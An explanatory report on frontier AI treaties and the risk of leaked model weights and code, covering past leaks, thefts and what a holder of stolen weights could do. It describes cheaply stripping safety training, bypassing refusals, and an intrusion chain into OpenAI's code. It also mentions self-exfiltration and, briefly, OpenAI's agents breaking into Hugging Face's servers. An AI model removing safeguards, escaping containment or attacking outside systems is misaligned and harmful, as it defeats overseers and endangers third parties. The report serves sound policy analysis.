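# International regulation of frontier AI development and the risk of leaked models

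## What is an AI model made of, and what can leak?

International regulation of frontier AI is the attempt to bring development of the most capable AI models under rules shared by several states. The research organisation RAND (2024) uses "frontier model" to mean one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would limit or supervise the development of such models, in some cases to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. But a finished model is a set of computer files that anyone with full access can copy in hours, so these treaties could restrict who trains a powerful model and still lose much of their effect if one copy got out.

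How serious a leak is depends on what leaks. News reports use the phrase "leaked AI code" loosely, and it can mean a model's weights, the source code used to train or run it, the agent software around it, or unwritten know-how about training. These differ greatly in what they cost to produce and in what an outsider could do with them.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern general-purpose model is a neural network, a very long calculation in which each layer of simple units multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on the results. The weights are the multipliers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between units. RAND also counts biases as weights; these are numbers that the network adds instead of multiplying by. Weights and biases together are usually called "parameters".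 No programmer chooses them, and a person who opened the file would see only numbers.

Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer feeds the network a vast collection of text, images or other data. At each step, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a broad range of facts and patterns. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The processing power is known as compute, and a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

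RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised staff as well as compute.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers use the same family of methods to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Their own later rounds of training can be substantial. The French company Mistral offered a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026 and then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Lautier's *Mistral Large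 4* reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model types commands into a computer to complete a task, rose from 28% to 41%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview a similar score of 27%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, but the 41% figure rests on Mistral's own testing. If the 41% figure is right, a thief who had copied the preview would have held a noticeably weaker model than Mistral had three weeks later.

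Inference is the use of a finished model, which calculates an answer to the user's question without changing its weights. Each use costs very little compared with training. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Three words make about four tokens. Mistral (2026) charges $2.10 per million tokens of output from Large 4, or about $2.80 per million words.

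This imbalance in cost explains why RAND treats the weights as the thing most worth protecting. They are the product of all the compute, data and refinements of method that made the model expensive to build. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to run the model, compute for inference and the architecture (the plan of how the layers fit together). For the largest models, inference requires data-centre hardware. RAND notes that a skilled person might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune it for other purposes. But the thief cannot learn from the weights alone how to build the next model, because they contain no readable record of the training data or of failed experiments. The stolen copy also receives no updates.

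### How large is the file?

Mistral Large 4 makes a convenient example, because its size is public. Mistral gives it 1.05 trillion parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in one byte, then

1,050,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes.

It would fit easily on an ordinary two-terabyte portable drive. Transferring it would take about two hours and twenty minutes at one gigabit per second, or 14 minutes at ten gigabits per second if nothing else slowed it down.

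One byte per parameter is one of several common choices. Two bytes give more precision and a file of 2.1 terabytes. Half a byte, or four bits, should give 525 gigabytes, but Lautier puts the actual four-bit file at about 610 gigabytes, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Unsloth, an outside group, has compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, though nobody has published a measurement of what it loses. Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at any one step, which reduces computation but not file size, since a different question may use different parameters.

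Larger models include Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which Tom's Hardware lists at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill 2.8 terabytes. The sizes of the leading American models are harder to calculate because their developers generally don't publish parameter counts. RAND, relying on an outside estimate, put GPT-4's size in the terabytes.

RAND draws a more hopeful lesson from these sizes, which is that a file of several terabytes is easier to guard than a short document because copying it takes time and produces traffic that a security team can notice. Sending a terabyte across a monitored network is conspicuous, though someone could still easily carry it out of the building.

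### Source code, agent software and know-how

Source code is the text that human programmers write. In an AI company, it includes the programs that train a model by spreading the work over thousands of chips and adjusting the weights, the programs that run the trained model, and the code of the products built on it. Its cost is mainly engineers' time and the experiments that tested it. A rival who obtained the training code could study the developer's methods and adopt the good ones, and an attacker could search it for security flaws. To get a model, either would still have to assemble the data and pay for the training run, which together make up most of the cost.

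Meta's Llama models are the reverse case. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights and the inference code but withheld the training code. People all over the world could still run and adapt the models. Training code therefore matters much less than weights in determining whether a stranger can use a model's abilities right away.

Agent software, which many researchers call scaffolding, is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model*, such as GPT-5, from the *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Agent software is commercially valuable because, with the right version, a model can plan a long task, edit files and run programs. But it is ordinary software, and a company can write it for far less than it costs to train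 a frontier model. Someone who has only the agent software can read the developer's instructions to the model, learn how the tools fit together and attach a different model to them, but cannot get the original model's ability from it. The leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was agent software and did not include the Claude model.

Know-how is the hardest of the four to price or protect. It consists of what researchers have learned about which data to use, in what order, with what settings, and which promising ideas fail. RAND counts algorithmic improvements among the things a rival would need to reproduce a model's weights. It also observes that an architecture contains so little information that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many people in a company have to know it to do their jobs. The same is surely true of other lessons about training,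 which engineers take with them when they change employers, lawfully or not. Such knowledge could save a great deal of money and time for a company or state that already has chips and data. It is nearly useless to anyone without them, whereas stolen weights would be useful even to a buyer who knew nothing about training.

Training data is another component, though a less exclusive one. RAND notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, who can sell it to others. RAND also reports a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes.

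### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so everyone else uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral offered Large 4 only through its API from 6 October 2026, then made it open-weight on 29 October by publishing the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

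A model described as open source, rather than just open-weight, normally comes with its code under a licence with few conditions, and strict definitions require the training data too. Mistral's licence lets users modify Large 4 and build it into products, but they need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service. The licence relies on users honouring the contract, because it can't technically restrict what they do with the file.

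Whether a model is open or closed determines which safeguards remain in place. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs on the developer's servers, which screen requests and answers or flag suspicious accounts. A copy of the weights includes only the trained refusals. Mistral warns customers who run Large 4 on their own machines that they do not automatically get the protections on its API and must supply their own, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. The company also says that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in tests, but that figure applies to the model as released, and anyone who has the weights can modify the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says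 in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

A closed model that leaks becomes, in practice, an open-weight model that its developer did not choose to release. Bengio and colleagues argue that stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, but possibly without any of the mitigations, because a developer who plans a release can test for misuse beforehand or remove dangerous material from the training data.

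### Why a copied file is not like stolen uranium

Proposals for AI treaties often borrow from nuclear arms control, but the comparison fails for weights in an important way. Enriched uranium is a material, and each additional kilogram takes as much work to produce as the last. If someone steals a kilogram, the owner has a kilogram less, and inspectors can weigh the stock and compare it with the records. Advanced chips are similar in these respects. They come from a small number of factories, and each chip can be in only one place, where it draws power.

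A copy of a model costs only as much as the drive that stores it. The owner still has the original after a theft, so they may discover it only through network records or when the model appears somewhere else. No one can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues write that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that a determined person can still find it if others have stored or reposted it. A developer can fix a fault in a closed model for all its users at once, but it can't fix leaked copies on other people's computers.

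Nuclear history offers a closer parallel to leaked source code than to leaked weights. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed years to build and run the machines. Someone with stolen weights has no comparable wait, because weights are the finished product of training rather than instructions for it. The remaining physical bottleneck is the hardware for inference.

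Containment can mean keeping the model file from leaking, or keeping a running AI agent within the computers, accounts and permissions it has been given. The standard method for the second is sandboxing, which Bengio and colleagues describe as limiting the ways an agent can directly affect the world, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. They add that this is not always possible when the agent's job is to act in the world.

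Containment of a model's weights and containment of the running system can fail separately. A thief can copy the weights of a model that isn't running, and an agent can attack outside computers while its weights stay in place, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. Both fail in self-exfiltration, where a running AI system copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

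### Treaties, declarations and verification

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Governments usually sign it and then ratify it as their constitutions require, and a party that breaks it violates a legal obligation to the others. A political declaration records what governments say they believe or intend, and a government that later ignores it may be embarrassed but has broken no law. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, is a political declaration. It recognised particular safety risks at the frontier of AI but did not legally require governments to address them.

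A binding treaty does not by itself ensure compliance, because no world police force enforces it. Each party gives up something useful on the understanding that its rivals will too, and if it cannot tell whether they have, it has a reason to cheat as a hedge. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, one of its original parties, ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, is supposed to make cheating likely enough to be discovered that honest parties can safely keep complying. Much of nuclear verification consists of measuring material and monitoring the plants that produce it. An inspector can measure very little about model weights, which is one reason to count something physical instead, such as the chips.

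## Which AI models and code have leaked, and what happened to them?

The weights of two well-known language models have leaked: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. Both models are far behind today's best, but they are still the clearest examples of what happens to weights after a leak. The best-documented leak since then, in 2026, was of the source code for Anthropic's Claude Code.

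### LLaMA and "miqu"

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The four models together had about 117 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they took up about 235 gigabytes, which would take a little over five hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

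Within a week of the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that stored each parameter in about four bits so that the smaller models could run on a laptop. Three days later, a Stanford University group presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model (a case of distillation) and spent less than $600. It published the examples and the method, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

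Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that hosted copies or download scripts, and some of these were removed, but the torrent kept circulating. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the leak had happened. The following month, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, as an open-weight model that most companies could use commercially, and after that few people had reason to look for the leaked original.

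An anonymous user posted the Mistral model on Hugging Face in late January 2024 under the name "miqu-1-70b". The files were compressed versions of the model's 70 billion parameters. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which was closed. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. He did not demand its removal, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might credit Mistral. Other users converted the compressed files back to a format suitable for fine-tuning and made many variants. Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy to the person who leaked it but can't stop others from using the file.

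### Claude Code, 31 March 2026

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, on 31 March 2026. The leak did not expose the weights of any Claude model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

A packaging error exposed the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public registry where developers download software. The distributed version is normally compressed into a form that people can hardly read. A file called a source map links the compressed code to the readable original so that Anthropic's engineers can trace faults. Version 2.1.88 mistakenly included this file. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source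 leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that the archive contained 1,906 files and about 513,000 lines. The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the source map and announced it on X.

Anthropic described the leak as human error, not a security breach. Its engineer Boris Cherny said that releasing the software involved a few manual steps and the team had got one wrong, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. It was the second such mistake, after an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025. Anthropic withdrew that earlier version and had the public copies taken down.

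Competitors could learn a good deal from the code. Nolan points out that some of Claude Code's ability comes from the agent software, not the model. Outsiders had already worked out parts of that software, but the leak gave the first clear view of how Claude Code assembles the background information it sends to the model with each request, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat. Axios adds that the code contained dozens of switches for unreleased features that looked finished, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might also help skilled attackers get around its safeguards.

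Copies appeared within hours on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The Czech site Root.cz, in *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků*, counted more than 41,500 forks, which are copies of a repository (a project's folder of files) made under users' own accounts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 8,100 repositories that GitHub later disabled. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports that people also archived the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown requests.

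Criminals used the demand for the leaked software to spread malware. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found a GitHub repository that offered a supposedly "unlocked" version. The download installed one program that steals information from the victim's computer and another that routes internet traffic through it. Help Net Security reports that the link appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak.

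### What the takedown achieved

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that protects a website from liability for what its users upload if the site promptly removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains. No judge reviews the complaint first. A user who objects can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*.

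In its complaint, Anthropic named a repository called nirholas/claude-code and stated that most of its forks infringed to the same extent. When a network of forks contains more than 100 repositories, as this one did, GitHub acts on such a claim by disabling the whole network without checking each copy, according to PiunikaWeb. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, a figure that news reports often describe incorrectly as the number of takedown notices. Anthropic had used almost the same wording in a March 2025 notice over the earlier code, telling GitHub that it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most of them infringed (Anthropic, 2025).

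This time, takedown notices also went to developers who had copied nothing secret. They had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation. One of them, known as Theo, had only edited a set of instructions in his fork. Cherny wrote that these takedowns were unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix the problem. Anthropic then cut its demand to one repository and 96 named forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which draws on PCMag's reporting. Jenkins says this happened within hours. GitHub could then restore the other repositories.

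Such overreach results partly from how the system works. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, about 18 per notice. An owner who wants to stop a leak has a strong incentive to claim broadly and correct mistakes later, because each hour of delay allows more copies.

### The overnight rewrite

While the copies were coming down, a South Korean developer named Sigrid Jin rebuilt the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python instead of TypeScript, and published it as "claw-code" before sunrise. The takedown did not cover his version. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that he used oh-my-codex, a tool for directing AI programming agents. According to Root.cz, the repository collected 50,000 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, in two hours. It was still online when Jenkins wrote about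 it a month later.

Such a rewrite relies on the legal theory that copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does. Companies have used this theory for decades to do what is called a clean-room rewrite. One group of engineers studies the original and describes its functions. A second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. If the new program resembles the old one, the company can show that nobody copied it.

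Jin's project fits this model poorly. One person with AI tools did the work in a night, and according to the project's disclaimer, the repository is "now centred on" Python code rather than the exposed original. Jenkins thinks that claw-code is probably not original enough to be an independent work and would count as a derivative, which needs the owner's permission. But she also sees a weakness in Anthropic's position, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US courts have refused copyright to works that an AI system creates by itself. Anthropic would have to show that its engineers contributed enough to be the authors. No court has decided either question.

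That weakness might be greater for model weights. According to GitHub's guide for copyright owners, facts, including data, generally do not qualify for protection. No person chooses the numbers in a weights file. Hosting sites removed some copies of LLaMA after Meta sent copyright complaints, but a court might not agree that the weights are protected. A developer whose weights leaked could also sue for theft of trade secrets, but that works best against the person who took them and poorly against thousands of strangers who download the file from a public site.

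A takedown can only remove copies of leaked code. The useful part of agent software is its design, which a reader can reproduce without copying a line, and AI programming tools have cut the time this takes from months to hours. Leaked weights can be used without rewriting, since an exact copy is already a working model.

### Secrets taken from Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of company material from May 2022 to April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those,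 which helped him avoid immediate detection. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and prosecutors said its documents showed plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the crime as theft for the benefit of the Chinese state. Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026), but the theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000,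 while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500. The sentence was mild, given that each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. It also came almost three years after Ding left Google, and it cannot remove what he learned from the documents.

OpenAI lost similar information in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because no customer data was involved, and they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual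 with no link to a foreign government.

In 2026 three researchers at the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code on GitHub and told the company about it. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, sets out the steps. OpenAI's public user forum ran on a program called Discourse, which used a free tool to process uploaded images. The tool had a flaw that let a specially made image insert malicious code. Its developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. The researchers built an attack with the help of Anthropic's models and took control of the forum. They then found a mistake in the login system that OpenAI's employees used for both the forum and sensitive internal systems, and took over an employee's account, which gave them access to the code. (Deutscher dates the attack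 to 23 and 24 June, but she also says that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the second day, and that release came in July.)

OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the researchers' report. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held the company's "algorithmic secrets". The intrusion was a security test, as International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) notes. There is no sign that the researchers passed the code on, but a less scrupulous intruder could have got in the same way without reporting it.

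### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are consistent with this finding if "theft" means taking weights from a developer that had not shared them. An older, smaller case seems to contradict it. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools. NovelAI confirmed the breach, and its image-generation models then circulated by torrent and became the starting point for many amateur models. The finding is therefore safest to read as a statement about the leading developers' models.

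No leading developer has publicly confirmed such a theft since then, although several other intrusions were reported in 2026. In October the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had postponed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*. The delay is evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, but it does not imply that anyone had stolen its weights.

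The lack of any report that the weights of a leading closed model have been posted publicly is strong evidence that this has not happened, because the world would know within a day, as it did with LLaMA. Secret thefts are harder to rule out, since a state or rival company that stole weights for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of whether the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes such a theft by a foreign state among its scenarios.

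The victim might not notice a leak either. Ding copied documents for almost a year. In April 2026 a small group of users on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about forty organisations because of its hacking ability. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the group used it regularly, as Landymore reports in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*. Anthropic said that it was investigating but had found no evidence of unauthorised access. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, and the story rests on that one source. If the story is true, Anthropic learned of the access from a journalist.

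A developer that discovers a theft may still keep it secret, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the forum intrusion. Disclosure invites lawsuits and alarms customers, and intelligence agencies may not want the thief to know what they have found out.

A rough calculation shows how little silence proves under these conditions. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone put the chance that a state had secretly stolen a leading model at 20%, and thought that such a theft would become public one time in five. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of a theft that stayed secret is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of no theft at all is 0.8. Given that no theft has become public, the probability that one took place is

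0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.8) ≈ 17%.

The lack of public reports has lowered the estimate by only about three percentage points. If 99% of such thefts became public, the same lack of reports would lower it to about 0.25%.

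## What could someone do with a leaked frontier model?

Someone who holds the weights of a frontier model can run it privately, remove its trained refusals and use it for anything it does well. A criminal with one rented server could do this on a small scale, and a state or large company could do it on a large scale. The evidence that a leaked model would help attackers is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons.

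### Hardware, engineers and software

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculation. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 1,050 gigabytes, so it just fits. The remaining 78 gigabytes must hold the text the model is working on, which limits how many long tasks it can handle at once. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes in theory and about 610 in practice, which leaves almost half the memory free. The larger Kimi K3 would need three such servers at one byte per parameter, or two at half a byte.

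In 2025 a server of this kind cost very roughly $300,000 to $400,000 to buy, or $20 to $30 an hour to rent. At $25 an hour, a week's rent is $4,200, which many individuals could pay. A successful ransomware gang could buy the server outright, and states, universities and technology companies already own many. But a thief who rents must put the stolen file on another company's machines and leave a record of payment.

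The thief also needs software to run the model. Free programs such as vLLM can run most published architectures, and one competent engineer can set them up. If a closed model has an unusual architecture, engineers would have to work out its structure and write the missing code. That might take a small team weeks, but it is far easier than training a model. Agent software is even easier to get, since free versions exist and the source code of Claude Code has been public since March 2026.

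### Why the safeguards would not survive

A developer that runs its own model can see what people do with it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run stolen weights on their own server, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably would not have known what they were doing.

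Of a frontier model's safeguards, only the trained refusals would come with a stolen copy. These are often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. When AISI tested two recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered the testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past this with little effort.

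Removing a model's refusals is cheap. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with one chip and less than $200. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests, and its general ability hardly changed. A frontier model is perhaps ten to forty times larger, so removing its refusals would cost more, but still very little compared with training it. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a term used for models with their refusals removed and found more than 8,000. Many of these must be small models or near-duplicates, so the number is better evidence of how common the practice is than of how dangerous it is.

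Developers are working on safeguards that resist removal, but no one has shown that they would withstand a determined thief. This matters most when developers are least sure that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A leak would remove most of the protection that justified those releases.

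### How much would it help a hacker?

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since its founding in 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. In short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The hardest of these normally require a human with more than ten years' experience. In a "cyber range", the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

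Before April 2025, no model could complete a short expert-level cyber task. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

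With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the ranking of Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5 means little. But the results do show that some models can now complete such an attack without human help. An attacker who can afford nine failed runs may not care much about the exact rate. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a run at the full limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85 at the developer's prices.

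The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no security staff trying to stop the intruder and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, similarly reports that this later model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not successfully attack a fully hardened one.

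Attackers have used AI outside the laboratory too. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion campaign that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which the attackers automated 80% to 90% of the work and stepped in only at critical decisions. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out entirely by itself. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

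Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records a fair reply from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. But people could use GPT-5.5 only through services where OpenAI could filter requests and ban accounts, so its release is good evidence about a powerful model with its safeguards in place and weaker evidence about a stolen one.

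Criminals with a private copy could also use the model without an AI company being able to cut them off. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and requests code that antivirus programs won't recognise. The service can stop this by suspending the attacker's account. An attacker who ran the model on a private server would have no account to suspend, though the police or a hosting company could still shut down the server if they found it.

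### Biology and other misuse

The best experimental evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.76).

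The trial is reassuring, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Those percentages represent four successes in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant either. A pooled estimate made after the trial put the AI group's chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success, made no difference or raised it substantially.

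The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025. The trial did not test how much a later model could help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills that most of the beginners lacked. A stolen model would not supply those skills, a laboratory or materials, so it would probably help a state programme or an expert group more than an isolated amateur. Specialised biological models raise a related problem. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training worked well in open-weight protein models, but the protection did not necessarily last once someone fine-tuned them.

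People have already misused open-weight models, mostly for tasks that don't require a frontier model. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on criminal forums for writing fraudulent emails and malware. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. The same year the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month and judged almost 3,000 of them criminal. It warned that offenders could use openly available models to make such images offline without any company detecting them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

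These cases show that people do use a model without supervision when it is good enough for their purpose. They are weak evidence about the worst outcomes, because until recently no freely available model was capable enough to cause them. Even the effect on ordinary cybercrime is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but that its role in the growth of ransomware and data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

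### The encryption warning of December 2026

A theft could also expose secrets unrelated to AI. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers.

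The warning is easy to overstate. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken or weakened. The guidance even suggests a larger version of RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta) reports that US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software able to break some encryption standards, but the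 official statements did not name any company or go that far.

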